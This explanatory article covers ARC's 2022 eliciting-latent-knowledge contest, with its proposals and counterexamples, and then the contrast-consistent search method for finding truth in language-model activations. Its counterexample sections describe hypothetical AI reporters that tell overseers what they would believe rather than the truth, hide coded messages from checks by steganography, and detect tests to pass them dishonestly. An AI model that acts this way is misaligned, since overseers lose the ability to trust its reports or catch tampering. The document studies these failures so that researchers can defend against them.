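# Eliciting Latent Knowledge in 2022: ARC's Prize Contest and Contrast-Consistent Search

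## The problem ARC posed in December 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to answer honestly about facts it knows, even when people cannot check its answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, gave the problem its name. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's first technical report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem, proposed a series of solutions and looked for ways each could fail. They worried that AI systems would come to make important decisions without telling anyone basic facts they knew about the consequences. Early in 2022 ARC ran a prize contest for solutions. That December, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt published contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses a language model's internal workings to tell true statements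 from false ones.

### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one on labelled data, developers collect examples with the right answers, called labels, and run the network on the examples. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

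The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Nobody decides in advance what these will represent. Christiano gave an example in the abstract of a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*: a network trained to predict the next frame of a video may learn to compute the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, because these help it predict the frame. Such knowledge is called latent because it is in the activations, while the network outputs only a picture.

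Developers also want generalization, meaning good answers on inputs outside the training data. Labels alone do not ensure this, because many different rules fit the same labels. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example. Suppose developers want to stop a language model from giving superstitious answers. They label "seven years of bad luck" as the wrong answer to a question about broken mirrors and "nothing" as the right one, then add more questions of this kind. The rules "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes" both fit all of these labels.

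### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues worked with a toy case throughout. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room on camera but does not know how to work the actuators against a skilled thief, so an AI system works them. It operates as follows:

1. A predictor learns to forecast what the camera will show. It takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and it puts out a video of what would follow.
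2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks. A further model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A search goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video earns the best judgement.

The problem arises because the search ranks videos, and a video of a diamond on its pedestal looks the same whether the diamond is there or the camera is showing a false picture. Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the search finds one of these, that sequence scores as high as a real defence, and its steps may be too intricate for anyone to see what they do. This can happen without malicious intent if the search is wide enough to include such a sequence.

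More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to depend on them. This was partly because a sufficiently capable system might get around any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors as the system found ways to defeat them. The predictor offered another way to detect tampering. It forecast the footage correctly, and the footage shows a diamond only because of the tampering, so the tampering must be represented somewhere in the predictor's activations.

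ARC therefore adds a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. They label the answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers then hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

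### Two reporters with the same loss

To see what the reporter might learn instead, ARC assumed a simple predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "a robber enters" to "the alarm sounds" means the chance of an alarm depends on whether a robber enters, and the net holds a probability for each combination. Inference means fixing the known variables and calculating probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the actions and the earlier footage, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage.

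In this picture, people also have a net, but its variables differ from the predictor's. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which goes through the predictor's points to find the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers that location, and answers accordingly. ARC fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then runs inference in the person's net to find what someone who saw that footage would conclude.

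Three cases show how the two compare. The question in each is "Is the diamond in the room?" Two of the cases have identical footage and come from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The third, a visible theft, provides a contrast.

| Case | Predicted video | Can people label it correctly? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
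| Visible theft | Robber carries the diamond off | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Theft hidden by a faked camera feed | Diamond on its pedestal | No | "Yes" | "No" |

On every case that people can label, both reporters are right and have the same loss, so the loss gives gradient descent no basis for choosing between them. The choice matters when a theft is hidden, but such cases never appear in training with a correct label. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If someone marks a hidden theft as "safe", the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the other reporter. ARC mostly set such mistakes aside, arguing that there are many promising ways to reduce them and that even perfect labels would not solve the problem.

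### The builder and the breaker

ARC judged training strategies by a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that world, and the breaker replies with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can still object that the breaker's world makes no sense and press for details. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

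*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* compares the game to ordinary philosophical method. Christiano had described the same routine in *My research methodology*. He drew on mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he found that hard problems surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists.

In a counterexample, the model must give a plainly false answer despite knowing better. It must understand the question, and it is enough that it can predict how people would talk about diamonds and rooms in all sorts of hypothetical situations. The answer must be indisputably wrong. Saying the diamond is still there after a thief has swapped it for a fake meets this condition, but saying so after a thief has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not. The model must also know that the answer is wrong, which is clearest when it correctly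 predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues did not formally define knowledge, and thought they didn't need to as long as the failures were this blatant.

One such world, however unlikely, is enough to rule out a strategy. ARC chose this standard because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. The standard was also practical, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time that one experiment takes.

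ARC defended studying a predictor that reasons with a tidy Bayes net, even though real neural networks are unlikely to work that way. It argued that a messy predictor will probably do something similar at least part of the time, and that it would be odd if honesty were achievable for messy predictors but not for tidy ones. Christiano wrote in *My research methodology* that he had seen no alignment scheme that benefited from complexity itself.

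That is a fair defence of simple cases, but when the breaker wins by describing a conceivable predictor that defeats a strategy, we learn little about how the strategy would do on the models companies actually train. ARC's practical advice reflects this. Given a powerful AI and no time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters on different data and with different penalties, including several that lose the game described below, and distrust any action for which even one of them reported tampering. They thought this might well work in straightforward cases.

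### Better data

The labels for the easy cases record only what a human observer would say, so the builder looks for cases where someone else knows the truth but the observer doesn't.

Suppose a trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the others and labels the results herself. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and says the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, so its loss goes up.

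The breaker then proposes a better imitator. It reasons with the same human net more thoroughly than any human could, so it checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. In training it errs only when the predictor itself missed the trick, and the direct translator errs in those cases too. Then the search finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The human net cannot represent that fact, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

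People could learn about transistors, and AI systems could help them. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this safely, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, all of which break a hard judgement into pieces small enough for a person to check. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work. The breaker replies that science might need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent adjusted the predictor's parameters until its forecasts came out right, whereas science, even when automated, proceeds by steps that people understand. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the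 model without safeguards, since otherwise developers would be tempted to skip it.

Under a speculative scheme called imitative generalization, people would adopt what gradient descent finds. A search looks for the change to a person's picture of the world that would let them best predict the footage, and the person then uses the improved picture to label the hard cases. The breaker objects that the concepts a model uses to represent the world may differ from the ones people use, a problem called ontology mismatch. The net that best predicts the footage may contain atoms but no diamonds or robbers. ARC worried most that it might contain nothing people would recognize as a concept. Someone using such a net could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room.

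The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that a person with ample time to inspect the net would recognize the right correspondence on seeing it. But explaining how the person would recognize it, for any net, amounts to solving the original problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement accompanying the publication, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

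A later theorem supports the pessimism about data. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the training feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that honesty is improbable, and it does not cover strategies that look inside the model, which ARC had turned to.

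### Penalties on the wrong reporter

A regularizer is a penalty that developers add in training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The reporter then minimizes

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same answer loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder needs a quantity that is dependably smaller for the direct translator.

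A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. Penalizing complexity therefore favours the honest translator as long as the dictionary is short. However, the human model has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues worked through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The people in their version see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. A translator must store the full pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern. The human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so with large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler program.

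Penalizing computation time might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator must run inference through the human net to answer a question, whereas the direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. But looking up a result in a net of 10<sup>13</sup> variables also takes computation, and the inference needed in training may be easy enough to take only a fixed, modest amount. Very hard inference, such as reading an encrypted message, could be beyond both reporters and so favour neither. ARC found this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever dataset could get round it.

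**Downstream variables.** The predictor computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the video is suspect, so the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that rips an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happened, while the human simulator also needs the predictor's computation of the rip, because its answer depends on what a viewer will see.

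The breaker imagines a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, whether or not he later steals it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, and gives the wrong answer if the diamond is stolen.

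ARC also tried penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to playing a Klingon recording to a supposed translator of Chinese, who must be a fraud if they translate it fluently. But a bad reporter can evade the penalty by checking whether it is attached to its original predictor and outputting nonsense if it isn't. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might.

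### Consistency across inputs

The last penalty compares the reporter's answers on different inputs. Suppose two worlds have nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that world is probably reporting what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues gave a subtler numerical example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to make the diamond look safe, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Suppose X is a feature of the actions that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one spot in memory, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% chance of tampering given X. A person who notices X but doesn't recognize its effect still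 puts the chance at 1%.

Given X, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from that forecast. A person would have considered tampering and a successful defence equally likely beforehand, so they would assign each half of that 50%, or 25%. Since either one is enough to explain the footage, they would rarely conclude that both happened.

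| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Vault stops the robber | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.5% at most | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The two events appear negatively correlated in the human simulator's answers because it works backwards from the footage using the wrong probabilities. The direct translator's answers do not show this correlation, so penalising it favours the direct translator.

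The wider hope is that lying consistently is difficult. A reporter that handles each input separately can always give the most plausible account of that input. If training compares its answers across randomly drawn inputs, its accounts must be consistent across an exponentially large number of situations, any of which could come up. ARC pointed to a result in complexity theory that a weak examiner can check far more by questioning two parties who cannot confer than by questioning one. With enough cross-examination, honest answers might require the least computation.

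The breaker responds with a reporter designed to pass the test. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for pairs of events that those answers would link suspiciously, and shifts its answers the other way while leaving the predicted footage unchanged. To do this, it needs the direction in which people misjudge the footage given X. Extracting that from the predictor would take a lot of compute. But if there is a model of intermediate quality that is twice the size of the human net, while the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human net, the reporter can learn the direction from the intermediate model with negligible compute. Its doctored answers may even look more consistent than the direct translator's, because the human expectations behind the test also contain errors.

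This led ARC to suspect that some false but consistent story always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would determine the truth, but in practice people choose between consistent stories on other grounds, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. ARC also suspected that in some possible worlds a reporter could find such a false story quickly, because the checks depend mostly on the human model and need not become harder to pass as the predictor grows.

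The existence claim is easier to accept than the claim about speed, which depends on an intermediate model whose size the breaker stipulated. ARC had only a sketch for the doctored answers, and said it would need to be written out in full before anyone could be sure that it achieves a low loss. Christiano and colleagues called their argument "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some consistency check would make direct translation require much less computation than any lie, but they could not identify one.

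## The prize contest and the counterexamples to its winning proposals

By the end of 2021, ARC had a list of strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and a counterexample to each. In January 2022, it invited the public to act as "builders" and propose new strategies, while its own researchers would act as "breakers" and look for counterexamples.

### Rules and results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. A strategy earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. ARC would pay up to $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered if it either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in the same idea, ARC could publish it with a counterexample, and later entries had to survive that counterexample too.

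ARC's list of counterexamples was hard to overcome because a strategy had to work even if the conditions behind all of them held at once, including tampering that no later action could uncover. Entrants could argue that some of these conditions were incompatible. ARC told them it was most interested in strategies that look inside the model.

Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC's staff then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

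The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people, which together earned $70,000. ARC counted eight winners but listed seven names, including an anonymous "P". Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries, but found that most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

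ARC published a counterexample to every family of winning proposals it described, so winning a prize did not mean solving ELK. The winners had only forced ARC to assume something new. ARC also cautioned against reading much into a rejection, since some interesting ideas didn't meet the condition for a prize and its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### Varied answers and scrambled reporters

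One proposal that earned only an honorable mention was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example because they are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's activations. The rationale was that when two worlds produce identical footage, only the direct translator can give different answers about them.

A reporter can vary its answers without being honest. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond was 90% likely to be safe. The reporter can answer "Yes" in about 90% of such cases and "No" in the rest, using the predictor's activations as the seed for a random number generator. Its answers then differ between worlds with the same footage, but those differences don't depend on where the diamond is. This reporter is only slightly more complex and slower than a human simulator, and ARC's list already included the possibility that human simulation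 is much simpler and faster than direct translation. Because the breaker needed no new assumption, the best proposals of this kind received $1,000.

Other entrants tried to detect a human simulator by the model of people it must contain. Training could penalize any reporter whose activations help a second model predict human behaviour. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to another task. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so that others can run it but can't use its inner workings.

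In the comments on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s contest results, one reader doubted that such scrambling could be done with little computation, citing an estimate that one known method would take 10<sup>27</sup> years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. An ARC researcher answered that scrambling multiplies the computation required by a constant, whereas the breaker can make the gap between simulation and translation as large as they like. The reader accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules, but still expected that in practice the people trying to read the network would succeed.

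### Answers that another AI can use

Random answers vary but are of little use, so the most common winning idea was to reward useful answers. A second model, the auxiliary, uses the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter earns a reward when the auxiliary does well. An honest statement that the robber has the diamond narrows down the activations in a way that even a limited auxiliary can use. An answer that depends arbitrarily on the activations may also carry information about them, but extracting it could take more computation than the auxiliary has.

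The breaker's reply is steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. The reporter could send the auxiliary coded messages through its choice of phrasing. It could also encode messages in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no questions like this, and the true answer to each is "Yes" 90% of the time. Ten honest answers carry about 4.7 bits of information, because most of them are predictable. Ten answers chosen as a code can carry 10 bits, so the dishonest reporter is more useful to the auxiliary. ARC thought that channels like these are essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that failed because of them.

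Prize-winning versions tried to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its answers. Some removed differences in wording or asked only questions with few possible answers. Some required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The reporter would then have to encode any hidden message in a complete account of the world that a person would believe, which may be very hard to compute.

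The breaker has to assume that the reporter can easily describe some parts of the world however it likes without contradicting its other answers. ARC's example was the far side of the moon. The builder can drop questions about the moon, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault open, including whether tampering took place. The reporter may therefore answer even that question according to its code. ARC regarded the breaker's assumption as a substantial extra one and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced ARC to make it.

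Hoagy Cunningham published his winning entry as *ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022). In his design, the same AI produces the answers and has to find them useful, so the reporter becomes part of the AI's own thinking. He agreed that the design's biggest flaw was that information could be hidden in what looks like ordinary language. In a comment under the results, an entrant with a note-taking design, evidently Cunningham, suggested giving one AI's notes to another. Separately trained AIs would probably invent different codes, so notes in a private code would be useless to the second AI. The commenter conceded that the AIs would probably share a code eventually.

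### An entrant disputes the counterexample

ARC had sorted 197 proposals into a few families, and one entrant, who had won a prize for something else, argued in the comments that it had put one of his or her proposals in the wrong place. The proposal ran the usual procedure backwards. Instead of training a reporter to turn activations into answers, developers train a generator to turn a question and its answer into activations, with a penalty on computation. To answer a new question they use Bayes' rule:

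P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A),

where Q is the question, A a possible answer and z the predictor's actual activations. P(A | Q) is how likely the answer is before anyone looks at the activations. P(z | Q, A) is how likely the generator is to produce those activations given that answer. The best answer is the one with the largest product.

The entrant expected the penalty to favour honesty. Given the answer "a diamond", an honest generator only has to produce the predictor's representation of a diamond. A generator based on human judgement has to work out every situation in which a person would say "a diamond", including those where a screen is in front of the camera, which takes more computation.

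ARC had grouped this proposal with those that reward useful answers and fail because of steganography. The entrant pointed out that using a code would not help the generator, because its answers come from the training data and its loss is lowest when it matches the true distribution of activations. The ARC researcher who replied said they might have misunderstood the proposal, and later agreed that it seemed more promising than the versions that steganography defeats.

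The researcher then sketched another way the proposal could fail. The generator might fill in the footage before the rest of the world. It would treat the person's answer as correct while the footage looked normal, but once it had generated footage that showed covert tampering, it would stop doing so and no longer tie the answer to a real diamond. The researcher called this "not yet a formal description". The entrant objected that nothing in training would reward such behaviour, but later withdrew that comment. It is therefore unclear whether the proposal fails, although ARC's original reason for rejecting it does not seem to apply.

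### Continuous answers

Marks is the only winner ARC listed for the idea that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. ARC illustrated the idea with a robber who steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. Anyone watching the footage can see the screen going up unless it does so entirely between two frames.

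Suppose the robber succeeds on every attempt and raises the screen twice as fast each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up too fast for the camera to capture. The reporter has to report whether the diamond is in the room.

| Attempt | Time to raise the screen | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | "No" | "No" |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | "No" | "No" |
| 3 | 0.25 seconds | "No" | "No" |
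| 9 | about 0.004 seconds | "No" | "No" |
| 10 | about 0.002 seconds | "Yes" | "No" |

The human simulator's answer stays the same between the first two attempts, whose timing differs by half a second, but flips between the last two, whose timing differs by about two thousandths of a second. This happens because the human simulator infers the state of the world from the footage. Even if small changes in the world make only small changes in the footage, a small change in the footage can lead it to infer a very different world.

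One could therefore search during training for pairs of inputs that produce nearly the same activations in the predictor, and penalize the reporter when its answers to them differ a lot. This assumes that similar activations represent similar worlds. The breaker imagines a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" hardly changes the activations but reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers then change sharply whenever a "not" appears, and a human simulator's answers could easily vary less.

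The builder might train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world can change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoids such cases, or at least makes the direct translator more continuous than the human simulator.

### Compressing the predictor's state

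Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous P, proposed limiting the information the reporter receives. A separate model compresses the predictor's activations into a smaller summary, Z, from which the reporter must answer a large set of questions. Training penalizes Z for its size, or for letting another model reconstruct the footage from it. They hoped Z would keep enough information for an honest answer but too little to work out what someone watching the footage would believe.

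In the breaker's counterexample, the compressor simulates the human. It uses the footage to estimate how likely a person would consider each combination of answers, and it assigns the shortest codes to the most likely combinations, much as Morse code uses its shortest signal for the letter E. The resulting Z contains only the answers, so nobody can recover other details of the footage from it, and it repeats every mistake the person would make. It can even be shorter than an honest summary, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

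This counterexample is less certain than the steganography counterexamples that kept some entrants from winning a prize. In its simplest form, the compressor has to list every possible world, and ARC wasn't sure a feasible shortcut existed. ARC conceded that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

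### Interventions through the reporter

Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers are connected to the right parts of the predictor:

1. A person questions the reporter about a case and picks an answer to change, for example from "the diamond is in the room" to "the diamond is gone".
2. Training finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give the new answer.
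3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed activations.
4. The reporter answers further questions, and the person judges whether the answers are plausible.

Training can change a direct translator's answer only by moving the diamond in the predictor's model of the world, and the predictor then computes the consequences. A human simulator's answer depends on the footage, which the predictor computes last, so changing the footage has few further effects.

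The test would be easier to carry out if each answer depended on a fixed set of activations. ARC doubted that this is possible in general, because a predictor that keeps a running list of facts might store the same fact in a different place each time. Without fixed locations, the breaker can build a reporter that detects the test by monitoring one small part of the predictor, called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the hypothetical case and gives the answer a person would give about it. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that changes the reporter's answer, and all its later answers sound plausible.

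### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers then train a series of slightly better predictors, M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>N</sub>, each with its own reporter, R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>N</sub>. They penalize the difference between each reporter and the one before it, instead of the complexity of the final reporter. ARC connected this with a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

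Suppose a human simulator requires 1,000 units of complexity, and each improvement in the predictor adds 10 units to the direct translator. After 200 steps, the direct translator has grown by 2,000 units and is far more complex than the human simulator. But no single step favors switching the reporter to a human simulator, because updating the translation requires 10 units of new complexity and switching requires 1,000.

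The argument fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of representing the world. ARC used its example from Conway's Game of Life, in which one model tracks individual cells and another tracks gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The predictor could change smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and slowly increasing the weight on the new one. The direct translator can't, because it needs a second dictionary as soon as the new forecasts carry any weight. If that dictionary takes 5,000 units, adding a human simulator for the new part takes only 1,000. The result is a reporter that answers honestly about some of what the predictor knows and gives the answers a person would give about the rest.

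### The worst-case standard and ARC's forecasts

In a comment on the results, Xu wrote that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason no solution was possible. A commenter replied that this "locks out the most promising directions", arguing that training data generally doesn't fully determine the model, so a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, which it can't do if it must work for every possible model.

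ARC rejected Marks's proposal partly because some predictor might represent the world as sentences. Someone who wanted a method for one particular network could measure whether its activations change smoothly with the world, and use the penalty if they did. ARC wanted a method that would still work if the next network were different, and it accepted that this meant not relying on facts about existing networks. The commenter's objection is strongest against counterexamples like this one, which depend on how a predictor is built. It is weaker against the ball example, because abrupt changes in the world would be a problem for any predictor.

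In their December 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand far better what makes it difficult. After the contest, Xu thought ARC was on track. It had spent about nine months on ELK and had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick, but it had not met anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at "maybe 1/3rd". The forecast for 2022 is hard to score because either kind of progress would have satisfied it. By the end of the year, ARC had changed its approach and had not published a worst-case solution.

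In late 2022 Christiano and colleagues turned to formalizing heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. For example, someone who knows of no link between two events can estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities, then correct the estimate if they find a link. ARC published a paper on this kind of reasoning, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in November. Later that month Christiano applied it to ELK in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He proposed explaining why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in ordinary cases, and raising an alarm when it makes the same forecast for a different reason, such as a faked camera feed. In posts that December, he asked whether anyone could efficiently find such explanations and tell different mechanisms apart. In spring 2025 David Matolcsi was still writing about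 both finding explanations and detecting anomalies in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

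## How contrast-consistent search works and what it scored

In late 2022 ARC was still looking for a strategy that would work on every conceivable predictor. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues took on the more modest task of classifying statements as true or false from the activations of existing language models. They saw its resemblance to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but treated it as an empirical problem on which researchers could make progress with current models. Burns suspected that a solution might have to exploit structure that trained networks happen to have, an approach ARC's standard ruled out.

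Like ARC, Burns and his coauthors worried that human mistakes would mislead a model trained on human text or ratings, so they wanted a method that used neither human labels nor the model's own answers. Burns argued that a method without labels treats questions the same way whether or not people can answer them, so success on questions people can answer would be at least some evidence about how the method does on questions they can't.

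Burns had three reasons to hope that truth could be found in a model's activations without labels. Keeping track of whether a text is true should help a model predict how it continues, since true sentences tend to follow true sentences. Networks often represent useful properties in a simple way. Finally, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and Burns expected few other properties inside a model to fit that pattern.

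### From a question to two lists of numbers

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. The resulting probe can give the probability that a statement is true but can't explain anything in words, so it resembles a very limited version of ARC's reporter.

The method turns each question with two possible answers into a contrast pair, the same text written twice with opposite answers. For example, x⁺ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ "Are cats mammals? No". The answers can also be other labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. One version in each pair is right, but training uses no information about which.

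The language model then splits both versions into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. CCS keeps the list for the last token at one chosen layer. In GPT-J, one of the models in the study, that list contains 4,096 numbers.

The two lists in a pair differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could use that difference to output 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text. Its probabilities would always be confident and add up to one, but its answer to every question would be "Yes". To discourage this, CCS averages the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each text's activations, then does the same separately for the "No" texts.

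Suppose one activation averages 5 on "Yes" texts and 1 on "No" texts, but is 5.3 and 0.7 on the question about cats. Subtracting the averages leaves +0.3 and −0.3. This removes the large gap caused by the answer word and keeps the small difference specific to that question. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but found this less important.

### The probe and its loss

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

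p(x) = σ(θ · x + b).

Here x is the list of activations after the subtraction, θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The weights also define a direction in a space with one dimension per activation, and the probe measures how far a text lies along that direction.

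Ordinary training would now compare p(x) with the right answer. CCS has no right answers, so its loss depends only on how the two probabilities in a pair fit together:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The total loss for a pair is the sum of the consistency loss and the confidence loss. ARC had considered checking whether a reporter's answers were consistent across an enormous range of situations. The consistency loss is about the simplest check of that kind, since it compares only a statement and its opposite.

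Say the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. These add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, so the consistency loss is 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.04 and the total is 0.05. The probe has in effect estimated the chance of "Yes" twice, as 0.9 from one text and as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from the other. CCS averages the two estimates:

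prediction = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = 0.85.

Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

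Each part of the loss penalizes a trivial solution that would minimize the other. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1 because it implies that both answers are wrong.

The confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so the best constant output is 0.4 instead of 0.5, as Roger (2023) pointed out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by also including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum.

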